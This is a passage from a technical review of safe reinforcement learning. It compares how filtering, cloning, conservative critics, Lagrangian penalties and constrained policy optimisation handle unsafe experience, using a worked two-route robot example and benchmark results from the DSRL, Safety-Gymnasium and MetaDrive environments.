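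|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Pushing a box | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Avoiding moving traps | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Pushing a block with a robotic arm | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Turning a pen | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Turning an egg | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The recovery buffer reduced TRPO's failures by 44% to 94%. It helped PPO-Lagrangian in five tasks and made no difference in the pen task. Intrinsic fear had the fewest failures in the first two tasks, but the lowest reward of any method in the first. These comparisons measure the combined effect of storing recoveries and replacing actions. They do not show how much of that effect depends on the stored experience, because no version replaced dangerous actions by another rule.

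### Separate buffers for a task agent and a safety agent

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) trains two agents on the same stream of experience, one to perform the task and the other to stay safe. Each agent has its own replay buffer, and the two buffers store the same transition with different rewards. When the system enters an unsafe region, a gate keeps new transitions out of the safety agent's buffer, while the task agent continues recording until the episode ends.

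The safety agent earns up to 1 per step outside the unsafe region. If it enters at step t, it receives a penalty of

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^t(1-\gamma)}.$$

The penalty grows with t to offset discounting. With γ = 0.99, an agent that stays safe for 200 steps and then crashes can earn a discounted total of up to 86.6 before the crash. Discounting would reduce a fixed penalty of 100 to 13.4, so a state from which a crash is certain could still have a value of 73.2. With the growing penalty, the value is −13.4. In theory, values are therefore positive for states from which the agent can stay safe and negative for states from which a violation is certain, so a filter can use zero as its threshold.

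Because of the gate, the safety agent's buffer contains no experience from inside the unsafe region. Sue and colleagues compensate by adding a loss that trains the agent to assign a fixed negative value to known unsafe states. This replaces the missing experience with prior knowledge, so the designer must be able to identify the unsafe region.

In a simulated car task where the shortest route crossed a forbidden area, the filtered policy had no violations in ten training runs with different random seeds. Its average return was 7.1, compared with 2.8 for a Lagrangian method that was equally safe. An unconstrained policy had a return of 46.4 but completed fewer than 2% of episodes safely. The filter also prevented every violation by three policies that had not trained with it, including a random one, and kept a PPO policy safe in 98.8% of episodes.

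In practice, the threshold had to be higher than the theoretical value of zero. Sue and colleagues chose 67.4 for the car after a search, and a soft robotic limb needed 90 because the simulator used for training was inaccurate. They did not test a shared buffer or remove the gate, so it is unknown how much the separate buffers or the gate contributed to these results.

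## Imitating compliant trajectories

The simplest way to train a policy on a safe buffer is behavior cloning, which trains the policy to imitate the actions in the buffer. Behavior cloning needs no critic, so the effect of the filter is easy to calculate.

### How the filter changes each action's probability

Suppose a policy π collects the data, a filter keeps the trajectories with the label y = 1, and a new policy imitates them exactly. In each state, the new policy then chooses every action as often as it appears in the retained data. By Bayes' rule,

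$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(y=1\mid s,a)}{P(y=1\mid s)}.$$

The numerator is the chance that a trajectory passes the filter after taking action a in state s. The denominator is the average of that chance over all actions, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. An action becomes more likely if its chance of compliance is above average, and its probability falls to zero only if it never leads to a compliant trajectory.

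For the two-route robot, which starts by taking the shortcut half the time, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.9/0.95 = 47.4%, the same result as counting the retained records. If the new policy collects fresh data and the process repeats, each round multiplies the odds of the shortcut by 0.9.

| Rounds | Probability of the shortcut | Violation rate | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0% | 7.0 |
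| 1 | 47.4% | 4.7% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 37.1% | 3.7% | 6.5 |
| 10 | 25.9% | 2.6% | 6.0 |
| 20 | 10.8% | 1.1% | 5.4 |

With a thousand runs per round, the robot would commit about 386 violations while collecting the data for the first ten rounds. An offline learner gets only one round, because filtering the same records again removes nothing.

The gap between the data and the policy is wider in longer tasks. If an episode consists of ten such choices and the filter keeps only episodes without a violation, the policy's probability of taking the shortcut at each choice falls only to 47.4%. The share of its episodes with a violation then falls from 40% to 38%, although the retained data contain no violations.

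Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, prove a stronger result by assuming that some policy can give every bad trajectory zero probability and keep the good ones in their original proportions. That policy is an optimal imitator, and it meets the cost limit if the bad set contains every trajectory above the limit. In their example, an agent takes one of four paths through a small deterministic environment, and the bad path has a reward of 3, a cost of 4 and a probability of 1/6. Removing it raises the expected reward from 3.5 to 3.6 and, going by the costs listed for each state, lowers the expected cost from 1.83 to 1.4. No such policy exists for the two-route robot, because a failed shortcut begins with the same action as a successful one.

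### Keeping only the best-paid compliant trajectories

A designer who wants high reward as well as safety might keep only the compliant trajectories with the highest rewards. For the robot, a filter that requires a reward above 5 keeps only the successful shortcuts, so the cloned policy always takes the shortcut. Its violation rate is 10%, twice that of the policy that collected the data.

Hoang and colleagues observed a similar failure in simulated navigation when they cloned trajectories that met the cost limit and reached a reward threshold. In both tasks tested, the cloned policy received more reward than the other methods but exceeded the cost limit. Selecting lucky trajectories could explain this, but so could the accumulation of small imitation errors, and the experiment does not separate the two.

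### Cloning safe trajectories on the benchmarks

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use behavior cloning on safe trajectories only, which they call BC-Safe, as a baseline to check whether their own method does more than copy good data. They collected the data with an online safe learner while gradually raising its cost limit, so the trajectories range from cautious to reckless. They counted a trajectory as safe if it had at most 10 violations. For comparison, they also ran behavior cloning separately on all the data, on only the high-cost trajectories, and on only those near the threshold.

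Each cell below gives the reward and then the cost. A reward of 0 matches the worst trajectory in the dataset, and a reward of 1 matches the best. A cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

| Task | Safe data | All data | High-cost data | Near-threshold data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 1.45 | 0.95 / 3.14 | 0.86 / 1.04 |
| Car-Circle | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 2.52 | 0.84 / 0.86 |
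| Car-Run | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.97 / 2.71 | 0.98 / 0.00 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.73 / 2.81 | 0.80 / 3.89 | 0.67 / 0.24 |
| Drone-Run | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.50 / 0.28 | 0.67 / 4.17 | 0.63 / 3.57 |
| Average | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.79 / 1.03 | 0.85 / 3.29 | 0.79 / 1.14 |

BC-Safe was the only one of these four that met the limit in every task, but it also had the lowest average reward. It is conservative partly because it applies the limit to each trajectory instead of to the average. If costs were spread evenly from 0 to 20 and the limit were 10, the retained trajectories would have an average cost of only 5.

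The other columns show that a clone's cost can differ greatly from the cost of its data. Cloning near-threshold trajectories produced a cost of 3.57 in Drone-Run but 0.24 in Drone-Circle. Cloning the full dataset was safe in three of the five tasks, and in Car-Circle it had a higher reward and a lower cost than BC-Safe.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test later the same year in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They introduced DSRL, a benchmark with more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators, and trained each method with three cost limits and three random seeds. BC-Safe exceeded the limit in 4 of the 23 tasks in their main results, compared with 17 for cloning all the data.

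The next table gives rewards and costs for seven of these tasks. It includes the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) and Constraints Penalized Q-Learning (CPQ), which also learn from unsafe trajectories.

| Task | BC-Safe | Cloning all data | CDT | CPQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car pressing buttons, level 1 | 0.07 / 0.85 | 0.03 / 1.38 | 0.21 / 1.60 | 0.42 / 9.66 |
| Point robot reaching a goal, level 2 | 0.29 / 0.78 | 0.54 / 1.97 | 0.59 / 1.34 | 0.40 / 1.31 |
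| HalfCheetah with a speed limit | 0.88 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 13.10 | 1.00 / 0.01 | 0.29 / 0.74 |
| Ant-Run | 0.65 / 1.09 | 0.72 / 2.93 | 0.72 / 0.91 | 0.03 / 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 0.28 / 0.74 | 0.24 / 2.13 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.33 / 3.52 |
| Driving, medium road, average traffic | 0.31 / 0.21 | 0.77 / 2.53 | 0.45 / 0.75 | −0.08 / 0.05 |
| Driving, hard road, sparse traffic | 0.17 / 3.25 | 0.42 / 1.80 | 0.25 / 0.41 | −0.05 / 0.06 |

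In the last task, removing the unsafe trajectories increased the clone's cost from 1.80 to 3.25. This is an exception, but it shows that discarding unsafe data does not guarantee a safer policy than cloning everything.

Two later papers add little new evidence about BC-Safe. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) reports BC-Safe results for all 38 tasks, and BC-Safe exceeds the cost limit in 7 of them. These figures largely match those from 2023, so they don't appear to come from a new test. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) leaves out BC-Safe. The paper uses different cost limits, and its cloning baseline copies the whole dataset, so its results cannot be used to rank BC-Safe against newer methods.

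### Conditioning on a target cost

CDT imitates all the trajectories. At every step, a transformer receives the last ten states and actions, along with the total reward and cost still to come in that trajectory, and learns to predict the recorded action. To run the policy, the user sets a target reward and a target cost, and the program subtracts each step's reward and cost from them. One trained policy can therefore be used with several cost limits, while BC-Safe must be retrained for each.

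Some targets are impossible, such as a very high reward with almost no cost. For these, Liu and colleagues add copies of the highest-reward trajectory that meets the target cost and label them with the impossible target. This teaches the policy to put the cost target ahead of the reward target when it can't meet both. Across the five tasks in their paper, CDT had an average reward of 0.83 and an average cost of 0.72, compared with 0.71 and 0.39 for BC-Safe. Without the added copies, CDT's average cost rose to 1.54.

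In a random environment, however, the highest-reward safe trajectory may have been lucky. If the two-route robot's policy is conditioned on a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, all the matching records are successful shortcuts, so the robot will always take the shortcut. Conditioning on the outcome then has the same effect as keeping only the compliant trajectories with the highest reward.

Liu and colleagues tested a related problem by relabeling up to 2% of the high-cost trajectories in Drone-Run as safe and highly rewarded. Removing trajectories with rare combinations of reward and cost kept CDT within the cost limit up to 1.5%, but not at 2%, where its cost was 1.32. Spreading the copies over several trajectories near the best one kept it within the limit at every level tested. Neither remedy would help the robot, whose successful shortcuts make up 45% of its records.

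The DSRL results are consistent with this weakness. CDT exceeded the limit in 10 of the 23 tasks, including nine navigation tasks, and Liu and colleagues report that it performs poorly on complex tasks in highly random environments.

### Learning which trajectories to avoid

TraC, by Gong and colleagues, also trains on unsafe trajectories but lowers their probability. It first ranks the safe trajectories by reward. It labels the top x% desirable, and the bottom y% and all the unsafe trajectories undesirable. The remaining safe trajectories are not used in this stage. In the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, x is 50 and y is 0.

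A direct approach would maximize the log-probability of desirable actions and minimize that of undesirable ones. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training could keep improving the objective by pushing a few actions ever closer to zero. TraC instead gives each trajectory the score

$$\psi(\tau)=\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where the reference policy π_ref is a clone of the whole dataset and α sets the scale. The score is positive if the new policy makes the trajectory's actions more likely overall than the reference policy does. The training loss is

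$$-\log\sigma(\psi(\tau))\ \text{for a desirable trajectory},\qquad -\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi(\tau))\big)\ \text{for an undesirable one},$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Each trajectory's loss also has a weight. The weight rises with reward for desirable trajectories, falls with reward for undesirable safe ones, and is always 1 for unsafe ones. Two further factors balance the desirable and undesirable groups.

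In the robot example, the policy depends heavily on this balance. The higher-reward half of the robot's 950 compliant records contains 450 shortcuts and 25 detours, so plain imitation would take the shortcut 94.7% of the time. With α = 0.2 and equal weight for every record, adding the 50 failures to the TraC loss reduces this only to about 93%. If the 50 failures together had four times the weight of the desirable records, the probability would fall below 0.1%. The failures provide evidence that BC-Safe lacks, but their relative weight determines how cautious the policy becomes, and that weight is not directly tied to the cost budget.

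On the benchmark, TraC exceeded the limit in 4 of the 38 tasks, compared with 7 for BC-Safe. The table gives average reward and cost.

| Simulator | Tasks | Cloning all data | BC-Safe | TraC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 21 | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0.92 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 8 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| MetaDrive | 9 | 0.42 / 2.06 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0.53 / 0.55 |

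The largest gain was in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, where TraC had almost three times the reward of BC-Safe at a similar cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, its reward was higher, but so was its average cost. Two of its four failures there were in tasks with speed limits, including HalfCheetah, where its cost was 2.50, compared with 0.54 for BC-Safe.

TraC differs from BC-Safe in several ways, including its preference for high rewards and its reference policy, so Gong and colleagues also trained TraC on only the desirable or only the undesirable trajectories in three tasks. Training on desirable trajectories alone produced high rewards and fairly low costs, but using both groups worked best. Training on undesirable trajectories alone usually produced very low rewards, and in one task a very high cost, because a policy can avoid the recorded mistakes and still make others.

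The reference policy mattered too. Without the initial cloning stage, the average reward in Bullet-Safety-Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. A milder change, replacing the reference with a uniform distribution, left the average reward the same but raised the average cost to 0.99. Nearly all of that increase came from one task, in which a four-legged robot moves in a circle.

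### Good and bad buffers during online training

Hoang and colleagues apply a similar idea to an agent that keeps collecting data. Their method, SIM, maintains two buffers:

$$\text{good: } R(\tau)\ge R_G\ \text{and}\ C(\tau)\le c_{\max},\qquad \text{bad: } R(\tau)<R_B\ \text{or}\ C(\tau)>c_{\max}.$$

R and C are the trajectory's total reward and cost, and c_max is the cost limit. The threshold R_G usually stays fixed at about the starting policy's average reward. R_B is one standard deviation below the average reward of the latest batch, capped at a maximum value. Safe trajectories with rewards between the two thresholds go into neither buffer.

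Each round has three steps. The current policy generates new trajectories, which the program sorts into the buffers. A classifier K(s, a) then learns to separate the state-action pairs in the bad buffer from an equal mixture of pairs from the good buffer and the current policy:

$$\max_K\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\ln K]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ln(1-K)]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[\ln(1-K)].$$

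Finally, PPO updates the policy with ln((1 − K)/K) as the reward. The paper prints this fraction inverted, but the version here matches the method's stated aim because it is high for pairs that are rare in the bad buffer. The task's own rewards and costs affect this update only by determining which buffer each trajectory enters.

For the robot, the starting policy's average reward is 7, so only successful shortcuts enter the good buffer. Failed shortcuts enter the bad buffer, and detours enter neither. Cloning the good buffer would produce a robot that always takes the shortcut, but SIM's policy update favors the detour. The bad buffer contains only shortcuts, while the mixture of good and current experience is 75% shortcuts and 25% detours, so the classifier associates shortcuts with bad experience. Favoring the detour prevents violations but lowers the expected reward from 7 to 5.

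The experiments covered six navigation tasks with a cost limit of 18 and six seeds per task. The starting policies came from PPO-Lagrangian with a looser limit of 28, which gave SIM more high-reward trajectories but also more unsafe ones. SIM met the limit in all six tasks and earned the highest reward of the constrained methods. In two tasks where the agent pushes a block, SIM matched or exceeded unconstrained PPO.

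SIM with both buffers also did better than SIM with either buffer alone in the two tasks where Hoang and colleagues compared them. This is better evidence for using bad trajectories than the comparison with cloning, because SIM can test its policy and collect more data, and cloning cannot.

The method still depends on finding good trajectories. With one of six random starting policies, it failed to reach a high reward in a pushing task. Replacing the fixed threshold R_G with the latest batch's average plus two standard deviations solved this problem. But where the fixed threshold was attainable, the moving one performed worse. SIM can also work without a cost function if a person or program labels each trajectory as compliant or not. In two tasks with such labels, it learned safe policies with competitive rewards.

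### Using unsafe data to train the critics

Unsafe trajectories can also help a policy indirectly, by training the critics that evaluate its actions. CPQ, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu introduced in 2022, trains a reward critic Q_r and a cost critic Q_c on all the data. It raises the estimated cost of actions that are unlike those in the dataset, so the policy treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe too. The reward critic then learns from the target

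$$r+\gamma\,\mathbf{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le d\big]\,Q_r(s',a').$$

The indicator is 1 if the next action's estimated cost is within the limit d and 0 otherwise, so an action that seems unsafe contributes no future reward. The policy update uses the same indicator.

With a limit of 0.05, CPQ would make the robot always take the detour, but it would allow the shortcut if a filter had removed the 50 violations. CPQ can also combine good steps from different trajectories, including trajectories that later became unsafe, which BC-Safe discards.

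CPQ was often either very cautious or very unsafe. It exceeded the limit in 12 of the 23 tasks in the main DSRL results, including the harder level of the task in which a car presses buttons, where its cost was 12.51. In the three MetaDrive tasks, its cost and reward were both almost zero. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the cost critic. The algorithm compares the critic's estimates with a fixed limit, so it allows unsafe actions when the estimates are too low and rules out useful ones when they are too high.

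The November 2026 method of Keswani and colleagues, FOCAL, also trains its critics on all the data but filters what the policy imitates. Its hazard critic Q_h estimates the worst future violation after an action, and a second function V_h does so for a state, assuming that the agent chooses one of the safer recorded actions. A safe state has a harm of −1 and a violation has a harm of 25, so a value above zero means unsafe. The policy update depends on both estimates:

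| State | Recorded action | Policy update |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Safe | Stay close to the recorded action and increase estimated reward |
| Feasible | Unsafe | Ignore the transition |
| Infeasible | Unsafe | Stay close to the recorded action and reduce estimated harm |
| Infeasible | Safe | Ignore the transition, because the two estimates conflict |

The third row keeps examples of what to do once a violation is unavoidable, which BC-Safe largely discards. The second row removes actions by their estimated risk, regardless of how each trajectory turned out. For the robot, the detour's average harm is −1, so the start is feasible. The shortcut's is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 25 = 1.6, so it is unsafe. FOCAL therefore ignores all 500 shortcuts, including the 450 successful ones that BC-Safe would imitate. FOCAL's filter can still allow rare accidents, because an action that causes a violation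 1% of the time has an average harm of −0.74 and counts as safe.

The policy is a generative network that turns a state and a random vector, the latent variable, into an action. At each step it proposes 16 actions. The program discards those the hazard critic rates unsafe and executes the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the least harmful one if none seem safe. The random vectors vary less near the boundary of the feasible region, which keeps the proposals closer to typical actions. This adjustment kept the cost within the limit on all four test tasks, while every fixed amount of variation let the cost exceed the limit on at least one.

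Many earlier methods weight the imitation of each recorded action by e^(A/τ), where A is the action's advantage as estimated by the critics and τ is a constant. Overestimating the advantage by 2τ makes the weight 7.4 times too large. FOCAL instead follows the critic's gradient with respect to the action, and Keswani and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of this update that grows linearly with the variance of the critic's error. When they replaced this update with weighted imitation in two tasks, the cost varied more during training and exceeded the limit at several points.

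FOCAL's average cost was within the limit in all 26 tasks tested, while a policy cloned from the whole dataset exceeded it in every one. FISOR, an earlier method that also estimates feasibility, met the limit in all 26 too. FOCAL earned more reward on average than FISOR in Safety-Gymnasium (0.47 compared with 0.33) and Bullet-Safety-Gym (0.54 compared with 0.39), and about the same in MetaDrive. However, in three tasks, FOCAL's hazard critic had approved the action in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that preceded a violation later in the episode.

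In a further experiment, Keswani and colleagues reduced the unsafe data available to both the critics and the policy by keeping only the 20% of trajectories with the lowest cost. They could not train on violation-free trajectories alone, because those made up less than 3% of the dataset for each of the three tasks they chose.

| Task with a speed limit | Reward, full dataset | Reward, lowest-cost 20% |
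|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Hopper | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The cost was zero in every case, so the filter made the policy no safer, and in two tasks it greatly reduced the reward. Some of this loss may reflect the smaller dataset, but no run used a random 20% of the trajectories to test this. The retained trajectories had average costs of 10.5 to 18.9, above the limit of 10, so BC-Safe would have had less than a fifth of each dataset to imitate.

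## Policy updates that must respect the constraint

Filtering the data for imitation does not directly target the cost budget. The two-route robot should take the shortcut half the time, but cloning, TraC and SIM can all end up at other rates. Two families of policy updates use the budget directly. Lagrangian methods adjust a penalty on cost until the policy's cost matches the budget. Constrained updates solve a small optimization problem, with its own cost limit, for each change to the policy. Both need an estimate of the policy's current cost, and filtering the data can make that estimate badly wrong.

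### Raising the price of a violation

A Lagrangian method subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of cost, like a fixed penalty, but it changes λ during training:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ rises while the policy exceeds the budget d and falls while the policy is below it. The learning rate α controls how fast λ changes. For the robot, the two routes are equally good when λ is 40.

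Suppose the price starts at 0, α is 1, and the robot always takes the better route at the current price. It begins with the shortcut, which exceeds the budget by 0.05, so the price takes 800 updates to reach 40. At 100 runs per update, the robot commits about 8,000 violations during those updates. After that, it switches to the detour whenever the price is above 40 and back to the shortcut whenever it is below. The average cost over time matches the budget, but about half of the individual policies have twice the permitted cost.

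Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) point out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* that such a method guarantees a compliant policy only once training has converged. They saw this problem in a task where a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a circle wider than the permitted area. The robot stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at about iteration 350, when its constraint cost began to rise faster than the penalty could adjust.

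A high initial penalty weight prevents early violations but can prevent learning. In two simpler tasks, an initial weight of 1,000 kept the cost within the limit but substantially reduced the return. The two-route robot would need 19,200 updates to lower the weight from 1,000 to 40, and it would take the detour throughout.

### Solving each update under a cost limit

Achiam and colleagues' own method, CPO, calculates a new price at every update instead of carrying the old one forward. Given the current policy π_k, it looks for the policy π that solves

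$$\begin{aligned}\max_\pi\ & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_r(s,a)]\\ \text{subject to}\ & J_c(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\,a\sim\pi}[A_c(s,a)]\le d,\\ & \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)[s]\big]\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

Here the advantages A_r and A_c measure how much an action's expected reward and cost exceed the current policy's average. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new action probabilities are from the old ones, and δ limits its average. All the states come from the current policy, so CPO can compare candidate policies without running them.

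For a neural network, even this problem is too expensive to solve exactly. CPO therefore replaces the reward and the cost with straight-line approximations. If x is the change in the network's parameters, the update solves

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta,$$

where g and b are the gradients of reward and cost, c = J_c(π_k) − d is the present excess over the budget, and H describes how quickly the divergence grows. The algorithm then shortens the step if the sampled data show that it breaks one of the original limits.

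Sometimes the policy is so far over budget that no permitted step can bring it back. This is the case if c > 0 and c²/(2bᵀH⁻¹b) > δ. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the limit on policy change allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

The robot's policy has one parameter, the log-odds of taking the shortcut. With δ = 0.01 and exact gradients, CPO changes the probability of the shortcut as follows:

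| Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Update 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 33% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| 80% | 74% | 67% | 60% | 53% | 50% |

Starting from 20%, the robot never exceeds the budget. Starting from 80%, the first four updates are recovery steps, and the fifth is an ordinary update because a single update can now meet the budget. The policy stops changing at 50%, where the implied Lagrange multiplier is the ratio of the two gradients, 4/0.1 = 40. A Lagrangian method needed 800 updates to find this value.

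Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on circle tasks and on tasks where the agent collects apples and avoids bombs. They gave the Lagrangian method the same limit on policy change as CPO. CPO brought the cost close to its limit and held it there, almost exactly in the simplest tasks, while the Lagrangian method often overshot or overcorrected. Results with fixed penalties were very sensitive to the size of the penalty. For the four-legged robot in the circle task, a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, and a penalty of 5 produced a policy that earned no reward.

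In most tasks, CPO also used a safety margin, adding to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This almost completely offset the remaining approximation errors, though CPO nearly met the limit without it. Researchers still build on CPO. For example, *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same update problem.

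### What the violation bound allows

CPO predicts the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. The new policy will visit somewhat different states, and the prediction leaves out this change. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here ε_c is the largest average cost advantage, positive or negative, that the new policy has in any state. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 1, the last term is

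$$\frac{0.1414\times0.99\times1}{0.0001}\approx1{,}400.$$

If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The theorem therefore permits 14 times the worst cost any policy could have, so it gives no protection at these settings. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the term to about 5,600 and the maximum to 200. To guarantee an excess of no more than 1 at γ = 0.99, δ would have to be about 5 × 10⁻⁹, about two million times smaller than 0.01, and training would hardly progress.

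The bound covers the worst possible environment, and CPO's measured costs were far below it. CPO's good record is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem does not explain. The two-route robot has no such error because it makes a single decision and cannot change which states come later.

### When filtered data set the price

All of these calculations assume that J_c is the policy's real cost. Suppose a designer cleans the data first and estimates the cost from the compliant records that remain. If the filter keeps only records with zero cost, the estimate is zero by construction:

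$$\hat J_c=\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}\mid y=1]=0,\qquad \lambda_{k+1}=\max\{0,\ \lambda_k-\alpha d\}.$$

The Lagrange multiplier can now only fall. With α = 1, it falls from the correct value of 40 to zero in 800 updates. Once it drops below 40, the robot takes the shortcut, which has a true cost of 0.1, twice the budget, while the training log shows perfect compliance.

CPO fails in the same way. On the filtered records, the estimated excess is −d and every cost advantage is zero, so b is zero too. The cost constraint becomes −d ≤ 0, which is always true. CPO then maximizes reward subject only to the limit on policy change, and nothing can trigger a recovery step.

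A looser filter does not help if its threshold equals the cost budget d. Every retained trajectory then has a cost of at most d, so their average cost is also at most d and the Lagrange multiplier can never rise. It may be reasonable to make the policy imitate only compliant trajectories, but the cost estimate has to include the ones the filter removes.

Updating the Lagrange multiplier requires only a count of the rejected records. The robot's filter rejects 50 of 1,000 records, each with a cost of 1, so the true average cost is 0.05, even if the rejected records have been discarded. CPO also needs the records themselves, because its update depends on which actions led to the violations.

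Unfiltered records from an older policy also need new weights. If the robot now takes the shortcut 80% of the time but the records come from the half-and-half policy, each shortcut record should count 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times. The 50 violations then give the correct estimate, 1.6 × 50/1,000 = 0.08. An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at every step, so it can become huge when the episode is long. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 steps gives nearly 14,000. CPO avoids this by collecting fresh episodes for each update.

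Fixed-ratio sampling without correction can make the penalty weight too high, since a batch that always contains 25% violations would keep raising it even after the robot had stopped causing any. When a safety filter blocks unsafe actions, the measured cost is correct for the policy and filter together. But if that cost stays at zero, so does the penalty weight, and the updates don't train the policy to be safe without the filter.

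### Updating the policy only from feasible batches

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicles through Parallel Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wen, Duan and colleagues, 2020) combines a data filter with CPO. The method, PCPO, addresses a weakness in the recovery step. A car may exceed its cost limit because it happened to start in a dangerous position, even if its policy is good elsewhere. A recovery step would then change the whole policy because of a few bad states and slow down learning.

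PCPO runs several cars in parallel with the same policy, each exploring a different part of the environment. At every iteration:

1. Each car collects a set of samples and checks whether CPO's update problem has a solution for that set.
2. All the sets train the value network and the risk network, which estimate future reward and future cost.
3. Only the feasible sets update the policy. If there are none, PCPO takes a recovery step.

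As printed, the paper's feasibility test is reversed and accepts the sets that CPO's derivation would reject, but the surrounding text makes the intended test clear.

This design keeps dangerous experience out of the policy update while still training the critics on it. However, the pseudocode seems to calculate the cost excess c from the feasible sets too, which would bring back a milder form of the vanishing price. Suppose four copies of the two-route robot each make 16 runs, take the shortcut 80% of the time and estimate the cost from the violations they observe. The true cost is 0.08, well above the budget. A set with one violation has an average cost of 0.0625, which is too high for a small update to correct, so only sets without violations are feasible.

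Each set has a 26% chance of containing no violation, so there is a 71% chance that at least one of the four is feasible. In that case, PCPO calculates a cost of zero and makes the shortcut more likely. Even if the robot always took the shortcut, 56% of the updates would still push it toward the shortcut. Larger sets would reduce this error. Taking the cost from the risk network, which learns from every set, would also reduce it, but the average would still leave out the most dangerous states.

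In Wen and colleagues' first experiment, four simulated cars learned to stay in a lane at 50 km/h. PCPO learned about 35% faster than CPO and over 70% faster than PPO, which has no cost limit. Both constrained methods kept the expected cost below the limit, while the PPO car left the lane several times during training.

In the second experiment, one policy controlled three vehicles crossing an intersection:

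| Method | Final return (best possible: 0) | Epochs until convergence | Expected cost (limit: 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCPO | 0 | about 800 | near the limit |
| CPO | −5 | about 1,400 | near the limit |
| PPO | −15 | not given | about 30 |

A collision had a cost of 50, so ignoring discounting, a limit of 5 allows a collision in one episode out of ten. That is a very loose standard for driving. The experiments do not show how much the filter contributed, because no version used parallel cars without it. The greater variety of data from parallel cars could explain some or all of the faster learning.

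### Overestimating danger on purpose

Another approach is to keep all the data and make the safety critic pessimistic. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a critic Q_C to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Its training minimizes

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_C(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_C(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_C(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

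where D is the replay buffer, including its failures, and y is the ordinary training target. The part in large brackets raises the estimate for actions that the current policy favors and lowers it for actions that are more common in the buffer.

If the critic can fit every action separately, it learns Q_C = y + α(π/β − 1), where π and β are the action's probabilities under the current policy and in the buffer. Suppose the robot takes the shortcut 80% of the time, but shortcuts make up only 50% of the buffer. With α = 0.1, the critic estimates 0.16 instead of 0.10 for the shortcut and −0.06 instead of 0 for the detour. Its average estimate under the current policy is 0.116, compared with a true value of 0.08. This pessimism disappears when the policy and the buffer agree, so it mainly discourages rapid moves toward new behavior.

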